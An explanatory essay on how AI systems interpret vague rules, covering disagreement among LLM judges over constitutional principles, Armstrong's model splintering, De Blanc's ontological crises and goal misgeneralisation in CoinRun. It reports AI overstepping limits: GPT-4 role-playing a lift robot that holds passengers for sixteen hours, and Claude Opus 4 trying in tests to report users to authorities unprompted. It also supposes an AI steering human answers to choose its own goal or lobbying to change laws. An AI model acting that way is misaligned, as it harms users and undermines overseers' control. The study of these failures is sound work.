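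All these volunteers knew the rule's purpose and still disagreed, sometimes splitting almost evenly. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested whether people mean different things by the same word. They recruited 1,799 people online and gave each one a target, either an animal or an American politician. Someone given "finch" answered 36 questions twice each, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. People gave the same answer the second time in 88% of cases, so they were not guessing, but two people picked at random agreed only about half the time.

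Marti and colleagues then used a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar answers without fixing the number of groups beforehand. They estimate that even a common noun has at least ten to thirty versions of its meaning in the population. The chance that two randomly chosen people shared a version was between about 14% and 70% for the animals, and between 13% and 33% for the politicians. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people said whether each animal or politician had various features, gave similar numbers. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery, but people disagreed about whether they are graceful.

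The participants might still agree perfectly about which birds are finches, so the study does not show that they would apply the word differently. For legal or ethical words, the more worrying finding is that they did not notice how much their answers varied. They expected about two thirds of others to share their answer, almost regardless of how many did, and most people in tiny minorities believed they were in the majority. Someone who appeals to the normal meaning of a word may therefore be relying on a meaning that many others do not share.

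A single person's concept can also change. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people dots ranging from blue to purple and asked whether each one was blue. As the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, people began to call purple dots blue, even when they had been warned about the effect and paid to resist it. When threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening. In another experiment, participants acting as members of an ethics board began to object to innocuous research proposals as clearly unethical ones became rare.

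Rarity can also narrow a category. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a paper about spotting cancerous cells, notes that people searching for rare targets usually become more reluctant to report one. The direction depends partly on whether they are told after each answer if they were right. When the question is whether a proposal is unethical, that kind of feedback can only come from consulting more people. A reviewer who screens an AI system's answers for harmful ones might therefore become stricter as the system improves, without deciding to.

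### Measuring disagreement over rules for AI

Companies that build AI systems also write rules in ordinary language. He and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong. They told GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a robot operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm. Two passengers wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them in the lift, and it was still keeping them there sixteen hours later, when one of them was crying. It had taken "harm" to mean mainly infection, which the law did not rule out.

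Training can also teach a model such readings. In 2022 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, introduced a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a written principle. Later, a model judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and the developers use these judgements to train the final system. If the judging model reads "harm" narrowly on one occasion and broadly on the next, the training signal is inconsistent even though the principle has not changed.

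To measure the problem, He and colleagues took 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution of 2023 and turned each into a requirement, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity". Five open models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, then acted as judges. They read real conversations between people and chatbots and said whether the chatbot's answer complied with the rule. For each conversation the researchers calculated the entropy of the verdicts,

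D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y),

where P(y) is the share of judges who gave verdict y. The result is 0 if the judges all agree and 1 if they split evenly. With five judges, one dissenter gives 0.72, and a split of three to two gives 0.97.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. There was a dissent in 94% of conversations for a rule that the answer must clearly recognise a right to equality and fair treatment, and in 86% for one about desiring only humanity's benefit, but in only 24% for one about opposing torture and slavery.

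Some of this disagreement may come from the rewording. Anthropic had written its principles for choosing between two answers, and it's often easier to say which of two answers shows more respect for equality than whether a single answer "clearly recognises" it. Judges who agree about what equality is could still reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot breaks the rule if it gives a user the recipe they asked for and doesn't mention equality.

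The team then tried giving the judges twelve instructions for interpreting the rules, adapted from a handbook of legal interpretation by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner. One told the judges to keep to the rule's plain words, another to serve its purpose, and another to treat anything the text did not cover as outside the rule. The team tested these instructions on 5,000 conversations, using the five rules that had caused the most disagreement.

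| The answer must... | Average disagreement, no instruction | With the most helpful instruction |
|---|---|---|
| recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| clearly prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| make few assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 |

The most helpful instruction varied from rule to rule. The instruction to read for purpose reduced disagreement about the assumptions rule from 0.59 to 0.40, but left disagreement about the human control rule at 0.66, no better than before. The instruction to keep to the plain words hardly reduced disagreement about the equality rule. For the rule about humanity's benefit, most instructions created more disagreement in conversations where the judges had been unanimous than they removed in others. Giving no instruction also favoured some readings, because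 all five models tended to read rules broadly by default. Most still read some rules narrowly, including one about avoiding toxicity and racism.

The other remedy was to rewrite the rules, as a legislature might. A single model judged each answer twelve times, once under each instruction, and a smaller model proposed new wording for the five rules on which these readings differed most. The researchers tried two ways of guiding the smaller model. In one, they showed it difficult conversations and kept the proposals that caused the least disagreement. In the other, they trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding agreement among the readings and closeness to the original text. Seven people then judged whether each revision had substantially changed the rule's meaning. The best revisions that passed this check did very well on the 5,000 test conversations.

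| Original rule, shortened | Revised rule, shortened | Disagreement before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and slavery | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, reputation and property | Do not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
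| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first three revisions replace a duty to do something with a duty not to do the opposite. This makes compliance easier to judge, since an answer about cookery now passes automatically, but the new rules also require less. A chatbot that describes medieval torture without criticizing it arguably breaks the original rule but certainly follows the new one. Most of the seven annotators thought that revision made no substantial change, though it had the lowest approval of the five.

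Without the reward for closeness, the method aimed only for agreement, and it replaced the rule about long-term risks with one requiring "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Judges can easily check whether an answer contains a song. He and colleagues accept that their method does not guarantee a revised rule matches what its author intended, and recommend that people review the results.

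The experiment also provides little evidence about open texture in Waismann's sense. It used everyday conversations, so it mostly measures vagueness and ambiguity in familiar cases. Twelve readings that agree about those conversations may still disagree about a new kind of case, or may agree on an answer that the rule's author would have rejected.

### Leaving the words alone

The constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026 is a long document that mostly explains reasons, whereas Anthropic previously relied on a short list of principles. Anthropic acknowledges that strict rules are more predictable and make it harder to talk a model into bad behaviour. But it generally prefers to cultivate judgement, because rules fail to anticipate every situation and can do harm when a model follows them where they don't serve their purpose, which is the same objection Fuller raised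 with his example of the truck. Anthropic also has a worry specific to machine learning, that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even to people it would not benefit, might learn the more general lesson that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

A few absolute prohibitions remain, such as one on helping anybody make weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic intends them for flagrant cases, where Claude knows or thinks it quite likely that it would be doing what is prohibited, and leaves less certain cases to Claude's overall judgement. This division resembles Hart's distinction between a rule's core of clear cases and its penumbra of uncertain ones.

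Anthropic uses "good" and "ethical" in the constitution with their normal meanings unless it says otherwise, and does not define them. It leaves open what sort of facts, if any, make ethical statements true. It gives more guidance on some words, including a test for manipulation. Where the constitution is unclear, Anthropic asks Claude to choose the interpretation that makes the document most coherent, considering the text, the explanations and Anthropic's broader intentions.

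OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, looks more like a statute. It ranks instructions by who gave them: OpenAI's come first, then those of businesses that build on its models, then the user's. It separates rules that nobody can override from defaults that people may change. Yet it too relies on ordinary words such as "honest" and "harm", and tells the model to consider the intention behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. It illustrates many of its principles with sample conversations showing better and worse answers, which work a little like precedents.

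There is a good case for using words in their normal sense. Any definition of "harm" that a company wrote today would miss some cases, and a model that followed it faithfully would miss them too. The ordinary word carries much more information, because people have applied it to many situations, argued about it and corrected one another, and a language model has learned from much of that argument. A person can also be decent without a theory of what "decent" means.

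But in a truly new case the normal meaning may give no answer, so an instruction to use it leaves the decision to the model. If Marti and colleagues are right, people may also hold many different normal meanings, each assuming that theirs is the common one. As a partial safeguard against eccentric readings, Anthropic asks Claude to keep a strong default towards conventional behaviour, and to treat a conclusion that seriously conflicts with values most people share as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. This should work well where most people already have a view.

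He et al. raise a different objection, that AI training has no equivalent of courts and appeals. A judge gives reasons in public, a losing party can appeal to a higher court, and the final ruling binds other judges. None of this happens when a model interprets "harm" during a conversation, and the user may not know that it has interpreted anything.

The companies can at least amend their documents, and Anthropic seems to have done something like this. In 2025 it reported that in tests Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users to the authorities for seriously immoral conduct without being told to. Luxi He and colleagues suggest that a principle about reducing risks to humanity could encourage such behaviour, but admit that the link is hard to prove. In its 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to rule out unauthorised reporting of this kind, at least for now, partly because Claude's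 judgement is not yet good enough.

That is a sensible repair, but the company noticed the problem, decided on the right answer and rewrote the rule itself, with no independent body to hear the other side. The repair also depended on somebody seeing the behaviour and finding it strange. A park keeper who misreads the rule about vehicles turns away one cyclist, who can complain to the council. A widely used model that misreads a principle may do so in every conversation where it applies, and users may never complain if the misreading looks reasonable to them.

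## Model splintering, or how features that went together come apart

A system would depend less on complaints from users if it could detect when a word no longer clearly applies. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and later at the company Aligned AI, has tried to define mathematically what such a system would have to detect. He observes that most everyday words stand for a bundle of features that usually occur together. Model splintering happens when a change in the model of the world separates those features, so that the word, or a goal that relies on it, can be extended in several ways or not at all. He calls the remedy concept extrapolation, which means extending the concept in a way its users would accept.

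*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, describes a hypothetical police AI trained on the old idea that people die when their hearts stop. The AI arrests heart transplant surgeons. The primer says that every concept outside mathematics can splinter in this way, which is close to Waismann's view of open texture.

### The sorting robot

Armstrong's standard example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality. In Yudkowsky's *Disguised Queries*, a new factory worker sorts objects from a conveyor belt into two bins. Blue eggs are "bleggs" and red cubes are "rubes". The worker soon notices that bleggs are also furred and slightly flexible, while rubes are smooth and hard. Then a blegg arrives that is closer to purple than blue.

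The purple blegg is a vague case, but its shape and fur still make it easy to sort. A blue cube is harder. Suppose a robot has learned to sort from labelled examples and describes objects by three features: colour (blue or red), shape (egg or cube) and surface (furred or smooth). Eight kinds of object are possible, but the robot has seen only furred blue eggs and smooth red cubes. A sorting rule assigns each of the eight kinds to one of two bins, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. The examples fix the bin for two kinds and leave the other six free, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit everything the robot has seen. Of these, 32 put a smooth blue cube in the blegg bin and 32 put it in the rube bin. The rules split evenly on each of the other five unseen kinds too.

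Most of the 64 rules are very odd. Three of the simpler ones sort by colour, shape, or surface alone, and a fourth sorts each object into the bin that at least two of its three features indicate.

| New object | By colour | By shape | By surface | By majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth blue cube | blegg | rube | rube | rube |
| Furred blue cube | blegg | rube | blegg | blegg |
| Smooth blue egg | blegg | blegg | rube | blegg |
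| Furred red egg | rube | blegg | blegg | blegg |
| Smooth red egg | rube | blegg | rube | rube |
| Furred red cube | rube | rube | blegg | rube |

If a supervisor tells the robot that the smooth blue cube is a blegg, only the colour rule out of these four still fits. If the supervisor calls it a rube, the other three still fit. Either way, 32 of the original 64 rules remain.

The ambiguity grows as the robot detects more features. If it also detects whether objects glow in the dark, there are 16 possible kinds of object and 2¹⁴ = 16,384 rules that fit the same examples. If it also detects which metal is inside them, there are 32 kinds and 2³⁰ rules, which is more than a billion. So a system that perceives more than its teachers did can find ambiguities in their instructions that they never noticed.

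Whether the blue cube has a correct bin depends on why the objects are being sorted. In Yudkowsky's *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside*, the factory separates them because bleggs contain vanadium ore and rubes contain palladium, so the supervisor can settle the matter by finding out which metal is inside the cube. This resembles Putnam's account of water, except that the factory's purpose is what makes the metal decisive. A toyshop might sort the same objects by fur alone.

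### The formalism

Armstrong describes a model as a set of three things,

M = (F, E, Q).

F is the set of features, which can be yes-or-no properties or quantities such as the temperature in a room at noon. E is the set of environments, meaning the combinations of feature values for which the model is supposed to hold. For Newtonian mechanics, E excludes speeds close to that of light. Q is a probability distribution over E, which lets someone who knows some features predict others. In the robot's training, F contains colour, shape and surface, E contains only the furred blue egg and the smooth red cube, and Q might give each a probability of one half. The robot can then predict with certainty that a blue object will be furred.

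Suppose the robot adopts a new model, M\* = (F\*, E\*, Q\*). Some of the new environments correspond to old ones. Call this group E\*₀, and let q be the map that takes each member of it back to its old counterpart. Every old environment must have at least one new counterpart, and it may have several. To compare the two models, Armstrong translates the new predictions into the old terms:

Q\*₀(A | B) = Q\*(q⁻¹(A) | q⁻¹(B)).

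Here A and B are sets of old environments, and q⁻¹(A) is the set of new environments that correspond to an environment in A. The new model is a *refinement* of the old one if Q\*₀ is at least as good as Q, judged by some mixture of accuracy and simplicity.

The robot also has a goal, in the form of a reward function R that gives each old environment a number. Let R be 1 for a blegg and 0 for a rube. R gives no number to a blue cube, because blue cubes were not in E. A *refactoring* of R is a reward function R\* on the new environments that agrees with R wherever the two models overlap:

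R\*(e\*) = R(q(e\*)) for every e\* in E\*₀.

If the new model allows all eight kinds of object, each of the 64 sorting rules is a refactoring of the robot's goal.

Under Armstrong's definition, a goal R splinters if it has no *natural* refactoring, or if it has several that differ noticeably in the new environments. A natural refactoring matches R closely on the old environments and can be defined simply from R and the new features, which must have simple definitions themselves. Armstrong rejects a broader definition, in which a goal splinters whenever two refactorings disagree about something that could happen, because almost any change would then splinter almost any goal. For example, even when the factory makes another ordinary rube, "count every red object except this one" fits all the earlier evidence. The colour, shape and surface rules all seem natural, and for each of the six new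 kinds of object at least one of them disagrees with the others, so the robot's goal splinters.

New features don't always have this effect. Suppose the factory starts making reddish-purple rubes and bluish-purple bleggs. The robot may need more words for colours, but its goal is no more ambiguous than before, as long as all the smooth cubes are on the red side and all the furred eggs are on the blue side.

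The order in which a robot learns things can also hide a splintering. Imagine a robot that at first notices only colour and has learned to count red objects. When it moves from the training room to the whole factory, it naturally goes on counting red objects, and it does the same when it later begins to notice shape. But if it had compared its final model directly with the training examples, it would have found that "count the cubes" fitted them just as well. Through two natural steps, the robot settled a question that its training had left open. Armstrong recommends that a system compare each new model with its original training rather than with the previous model. This would help against gradual drift, provided that the system keeps a good enough record of its training to make the comparison.

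### Gases, honour and smiles

The same structure appears in physics. According to the ideal gas law, the pressure of a gas depends only on its volume, temperature and amount, not on which gas it is. The van der Waals equation adds, among other things, the space that the molecules themselves take up, which differs from gas to gas. Where the old model had one environment, a litre of gas at a standard temperature and pressure, the new model has a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on. The map q takes each of these to the same litre of gas in the old model. Averaged over the different gases, the new predictions are at least as accurate as the old ones, so the new model is a refinement. A goal such as keeping the pressure in a tank below some limit carries over unchanged, since pressure is a feature of both models.

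Physics may be an unusually easy case for extending concepts to new situations. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, Armstrong says that physical concepts tend to have one clear successor because the underlying laws turned out to be simple and the older theories were approximations to them. Yet even temperature has two successors, since physicists define it through the relation between energy and entropy, while people still use the word for how hot or cold they feel.

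Honour has splintered into many more concepts, including reputation, chastity, a right to precedence, nobility of soul, personal integrity and a readiness to take revenge. People in cultures that prized it would probably have said it was one definite thing. Armstrong imagines Homer programming an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honour, and Charles Babbage, who designed a mechanical computer, telling a Victorian AI to protect women. Advising either of them to adopt today's concepts wouldn't help, because those will splinter too. Armstrong asks how they could have arranged for their own concepts to be extended well.

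Happiness is his example of a concept that has not splintered much yet. A happy person today usually has friends, good health, some freedom and a continuous sense of who they are. *Reward splintering for AI design* describes an AI that is supposed to make people happy and deals with them one at a time. After each interaction, the person clicks a button to say whether they were happy with it, and a happy click earns the AI a reward of 1. The AI learns to recognise smiles, and in its records a smile almost always accompanies a happy click. The reward could be for the click, the smile or a mixture, but the distinction makes no practical difference until some smiling people leave without clicking and some bored people click at random.

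The essay also proposes a way to measure how serious such a split is. Each candidate reward function r receives a weight

f(r) = exp(−d(r, R) − c(r)),

where d(r, R) is how far r departs from the rewards in the training data and c(r) is how complicated r is. Let m(r) be the highest value of r that the AI could expect to achieve if it pursued nothing else. The measure is then

Σ f(r) m(r) − m(Σ f(r) r).

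The first term is the weighted sum of what the AI could achieve by pursuing each candidate separately, and the second is what it could achieve by pursuing the weighted mixture. Suppose that clicks and smiles each have a weight of one half. One plan scores 1 for clicks and 0 for smiles, a second scores 0 for clicks and 1 for smiles, and a third scores 0.6 for both. The first term is 1. The second term is 0.6, because the third plan is the best for the mixture, so the measure is 0.4. If the AI discovers a plan that scores 1 for both, the measure falls to 0. The goal is as ambiguous as before, but the ambiguity no longer affects what the AI does.

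An AI can also separate features by its own actions. A weak AI whose job is to enforce the law has to take the law as given. Once it is powerful enough to influence legislation, it could do its job by getting the law changed to something easier to enforce. Features go together in human experience partly because nobody has had the power to separate them, so this kind of splintering matters most for systems more capable than people. But more knowledge can sometimes bring features back together. An AI that has learned to value both happy clicks and law enforcement may work out that its programmers approve of each, and use their approval to decide cases where the two conflict.

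Redefining a concept has more serious consequences when an AI uses it as a goal. For example, someone refining the psychology of happiness might give a separate name to the good moods of people with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories. This could be harmless if the concept is only used to describe people. But if an AI's task is to increase happiness, these moods no longer count toward its goal, and it may freely sacrifice them to its other aims.

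### An agent in a corridor

De Blanc asked before Armstrong what happens to an agent's goal when its picture of the world changes, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). In the case he considers, programmers define the agent's goal in terms of its ontology, the set of things and features by which it describes the world. If the agent replaces that ontology with a better one, the goal may no longer have a definite meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by how the atoms move. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects.

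The crisis can be avoided by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, because the possible readings stay the same whatever the agent believes. AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, does this by maximising the numbers it receives through a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because builders care about changes in the world, and an agent might manipulate a signal that only represents them.

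De Blanc's alternative is to translate the goal. If U gives a value to each state in the old ontology O₀, and φ maps the new ontology O₁ back to the old one, then U(φ(s)) gives a value to each new state s. If φ is uncertain and assigns a new state to several old ones with different probabilities, the agent takes the average value. De Blanc wants φ to depend only on how the two models work, not on how their states are labelled, and to be as close as possible to a one-to-one match. He therefore looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model imitate the other. The agent should be able to translate a state into the other model, predict an action's effect there, and translate the result back with little error. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings. He measures the errors with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability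 distribution is from another, and has a computer search for the maps that minimize the total.

He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best map from ten runs of the search matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, the second cell to the old second, and the fourth to the old third. It split the new middle cell almost evenly between the old second and third cells. The translated goal has a value of 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect.

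The method succeeds partly because of the chosen goal, since the agent can see the right end directly in both models. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, De Blanc's map would give the second cell a value of 1 and the middle cell a value of about 0.5, even though an observer might say that the middle cell is not the second one. The map gives every state a number, including states where the old goal gives no clear guidance. Armstrong's q also runs from the new model back to the old one, but it covers only the environments that the two share, so the cases that need a decision remain visible.

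De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states and to agents whose sensors and motors stay the same, and it requires far too much computation for large ontologies. He meant it to start a discussion, and suggested studying how people reinterpret their own values when their beliefs change. Later researchers have worked on other ways of translating between an AI's ontology and a human one, including natural latents.

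### One imperfect model to the next

Many theories of ideal reasoning start with an agent that considers every possibility and treat real systems as approximations of it. Armstrong thinks this is the wrong approach for studying splintering. AIXI, for instance, considers every computer program that might be generating its observations. If it moved from classical to quantum physics, it would shift probability from some programs to others, as it does after any observation, and nothing in its calculations would show that this particular shift had put its goals in doubt.

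Armstrong prefers to study how one imperfect model gives way to the next. Nobody has a complete moral theory that a programmer could implement, but people have some ability to extend their rules of thumb to new situations and to recognise when an extension is an improvement. They also seldom need a complete theory. If workers remove nearly all the unusual objects before they reach the robot, the robot needs only a way to handle the few that get through, not a general theory of bleggs. Armstrong adds that even an ideal model might leave out a possibility that turns out to be real.

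A system could also use splintering as a signal to be cautious. It could carry on normally while its goal has one natural continuation, and ask for help or act conservatively when there are several. One conservative method is to pursue a mixture of the candidate goals that rewards balance. Suppose an AI has learned from videos of happy people and cannot tell whether it should produce happy people (R₁) or videos of them (R₂). It has 100 units of resources, and each unit adds 1 to whichever reward it is spent on. If the AI maximises log R₁ + log R₂, it will spend 50 units on each. This produces many pointless videos but also many happy people.

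This works when the candidates can share resources, but Armstrong accepts that it doesn't work when two candidates are directly opposed. It also gives the sorting robot little help with a single blue cube, which has to go in one bin or the other unless someone has provided a third bin for setting it aside.

### Unstated and undetermined preferences

Armstrong distinguishes two reasons why a system may not know what people want in a new case. Sometimes people have a preference but have not expressed it in enough detail. The factory's owners, for example, know they want vanadium but never mentioned it. In other cases, the preferences themselves are undetermined. This is again the difference between ignorance and open texture. Asking more questions helps only with unstated preferences. When preferences are undetermined, somebody has to choose how to resolve the ambiguity.

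In *"Generalised" models*, a set of lecture slides, Armstrong gives the example of a Croatian in the 1980s who is both a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist, and describes such a person's preferences as strong but underdefined. Loyalties to Croatia, communism and Yugoslavia could coexist fairly comfortably while Yugoslavia existed. They conflicted after it broke up, and the person need not have had even a hidden ranking of them beforehand. Armstrong also said on AXRP that for most people there is no answer to how many human lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, though nearly all the answers they might settle on would keep both art and people in the world.

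People find it hard to tell by introspection which kind of preference they have. When asked about an undetermined matter, they usually give an answer, and may feel as sure of it as Edwin did. If their answer changes with how the question is presented, the matter may be undetermined. *Reward splintering for AI design* suggests that in such cases we might accept that several extensions of the preference are possible, have the AI take a cautious mixture of them, and stop expecting to learn more.

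The essay also describes a point where even sincere questions stop being informative. Suppose an AI can ask one of two questions and can predict that the answers would lead it to adopt very different goals. By choosing the question, it chooses its own goal and gets people to approve it. Its designers could give it examples of manipulative and honest questions. But a powerful enough system could also predict how its choices would affect any later lessons about manipulation, so it would have to rely on its own judgement.

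### What "natural" has to do

The formalism depends heavily on what "natural" means. Armstrong requires simple definitions but does not say how to measure simplicity. He also does not specify how closely a refactoring must match the old rewards, or how much two refactorings must differ to count as disagreeing. For this reason, he suggests speaking of degrees of splintering. Whether a model counts as splintered also depends on the choice of features. A rule that is simple to state in terms of temperature may be complicated in terms of the difference from a standard temperature, or vice versa.

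Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pressed this objection with the example of the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions that keeps getting longer, so every moment is new in at least one respect. The evidence that someone wants a high bank balance doesn't rule out that they will want a low one once the chain gains another block. The objection descends from a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" to apply to things that are green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue.

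Armstrong agreed that concepts splinter in this sense all the time, but replied that the number of acceptable extensions is not growing in the same way. He argued that a rule under which a value suddenly reverses is more complicated than one under which it stays the same, though he did not want to rely on complexity alone. He added that human values rarely reverse suddenly, and that people would say they didn't want them to if asked. Some strange candidates would also cancel out, since for every rule under which a value reverses tomorrow, there is another under which it doubles. Filan asked why the ordinary rule and its exact reverse would not then cancel out too, leaving a system that valued nothing. Armstrong answered that this is the same as the problem of induction, which asks why anyone may expect the future to resemble the past.

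This defence is reasonable, since scientists manage without having solved the problem of induction. But a scientist who extends a law wrongly will eventually make a prediction that fails, whereas a system that extends a value wrongly may predict everything correctly, and only the objections of the people affected would reveal the mistake. Armstrong's appeal to what people would say if asked also brings human judgement into the definition of "natural". That probably can't be avoided, but it means we have to supply information about which extensions people would accept, because the mathematics does not provide it.

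Armstrong noticed while working with image classifiers that new examples, even without labels, show which features no longer always occur together. If the factory makes blue cubes but every cube is still smooth and every egg still furred, the robot has to choose between colour and shape, but not yet between shape and surface. This narrows the list of candidates that matter for now, but doesn't determine which of them is right.

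Commenters on Armstrong's work distinguished model splintering, in which a system revises its own model, from encountering an unfamiliar case. Suppose a program has learned to tell cats from dogs using only pictures of black cats and white dogs, and then receives a picture of a white cat. The picture is plainly out of distribution, even though the program's features and probabilities have not changed. Designers might prevent this problem by controlling which pictures the program receives or helping it detect unfamiliar ones, but to prevent splintering they would need to change how the system learns.

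Armstrong asked in reply why the distinction mattered, since a remedy for one might well help with the other. He was most interested in what an agent could do for itself once it suspected it was out of distribution. He later told AXRP that the cases lie on a continuum, from whether a repainted car is still a car to a complete change of ontology. The formalism covers both, because a system can keep the same features and enlarge E, as the sorting robot does when the blue cube arrives. But the cat program has no record of which environments its training covered, so it cannot detect that E has grown. The commenters are right that describing a new case as splintering does not enable a system to detect it.

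Another commenter wondered whether the problem requires a new situation, since even in familiar ones a plan may match something the AI values fairly well and something it should avoid slightly less well. Responding to an alarm may also be difficult. A program that sorts pictures can show a person two of them and have the person choose the correct one, but a future system may detect that two of its abstract concepts no longer go together, when neither corresponds to anything a person could look at.

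Armstrong was unsure in 2022 whether the formalism was useful except as an aid to thought. It is so general that he could describe even very strange changes of ontology in it, and could easily invent examples where extrapolation succeeds and others where it fails. He also didn't expect asking people to be more than a stopgap for current systems. He thought the harder task was to get a system to consider the right extension at all, since an AI with both happy people and videos of happy people as candidates has already solved most of the problem. Many machine-learning systems produce only one candidate.

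## CoinRun and later tests of how machines extend a concept

A simple video game shows what can go wrong when a system produces only one candidate. In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, jumps over obstacles, dodges monsters and earns a reward only when it reaches a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play the game using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's behaviour according to the rewards it earns. The agent practised on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then put the coin in random places.

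The agent still jumped and dodged competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, which happens when an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. They think it may be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can bring about very bad outcomes, not only the accidents that an incompetent one causes.

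Anything that runs to the right will collect many coins by accident, so it is hard to say how often the agent failed. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training at Aligned AI. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%. The small difference may reflect only the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the coin lay in plain view behind the agent, which kept jumping against the end wall.

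### Two goals that earned the same reward

On every CoinRun training level, an agent would earn the same reward whether it was rewarded for getting the coin or for reaching the right-hand end. Training on those levels therefore could not penalise an agent for pursuing the end instead of the coin. The agent learned to head for the end, which was the easier goal to learn.

More varied training greatly reduces the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it much more reliably, and further variety helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which the agent learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins at varying points in the rightmost fifth of the level. But designers can use this remedy only if they know which features that occur together in training will later occur apart. In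 CoinRun, they would think of moving the coin only after noticing that its usual position left the goal ambiguous.

Even "reach the end" could mean either moving right or being at the end wall. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and its estimates hardly changed when a coin was visible. One part of the agent had learned to move right and another to value being at the wall, but neither had learned about the coin.

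An agent can also learn the wrong goal when that goal and the intended one don't match perfectly in training. In another game, the agent had to collect keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

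In a third game, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When researchers then offered it a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. As with the sorting robot's blue cube, colour and shape had always gone together in training. The agent that ignored the coin was wrong because its designers wanted it to get the coin. But whether choosing the gem was a mistake depends on what the designers meant by the yellow line, which the training examples don't determine.

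### Learning several goals before choosing one

An agent might avoid such mistakes by asking for help when it is unsure. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent consult a supervisor. Its performance consistently improved when it could ask for help, but when the decision to ask was based on the agent's internal state, it asked only after it had made mistakes. Further investigation suggested this internal state did not represent the coin at all. Such an agent cannot be unsure whether the coin matters, so it first has to learn that the coin might matter.

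Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, proposed a way to make a system find more than one. Their method, DivDis, starts with labelled pictures, such as cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier could get all of these right by looking at the animal or at the background. DivDis also needs unlabelled pictures from the new setting, including some cows on sand. It trains one network with several outputs, called heads, each of which gives its own answer. Training minimises the sum

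Σ error(i) + λ₁ Σ I(i, j) + λ₂ Σ skew(i).

Here error(i) measures head i's mistakes on the labelled pictures, so every head has to fit the original examples. I(i, j) is the mutual information between the answers of heads i and j on the unlabelled pictures, which is zero when knowing one head's answer doesn't help to predict the other's. The last term discourages a head from giving nearly every unlabelled picture the same label, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count. Rewarding disagreement would not be enough, because a head could then reverse another head's answers on the unlabelled pictures while relying on the same feature.

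The second stage is to choose a head. The method finds the unlabelled pictures on which the heads disagree most, a person labels a few of them, and the method keeps the head that gets the most right. One picture of a cow in the desert might be enough. A person can also look at which part of a picture each head relies on, and choose without labelling anything new.

Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds, with no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water in the training set. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that each system handled worst. Two independently trained networks scored 34.8%, and letting a person choose between them raised this only to 36.0%, presumably because both had learned to recognise the background. DivDis scored 82.4%. In tests of this kind, it did better with four labels from the new setting than two other methods did with 128.

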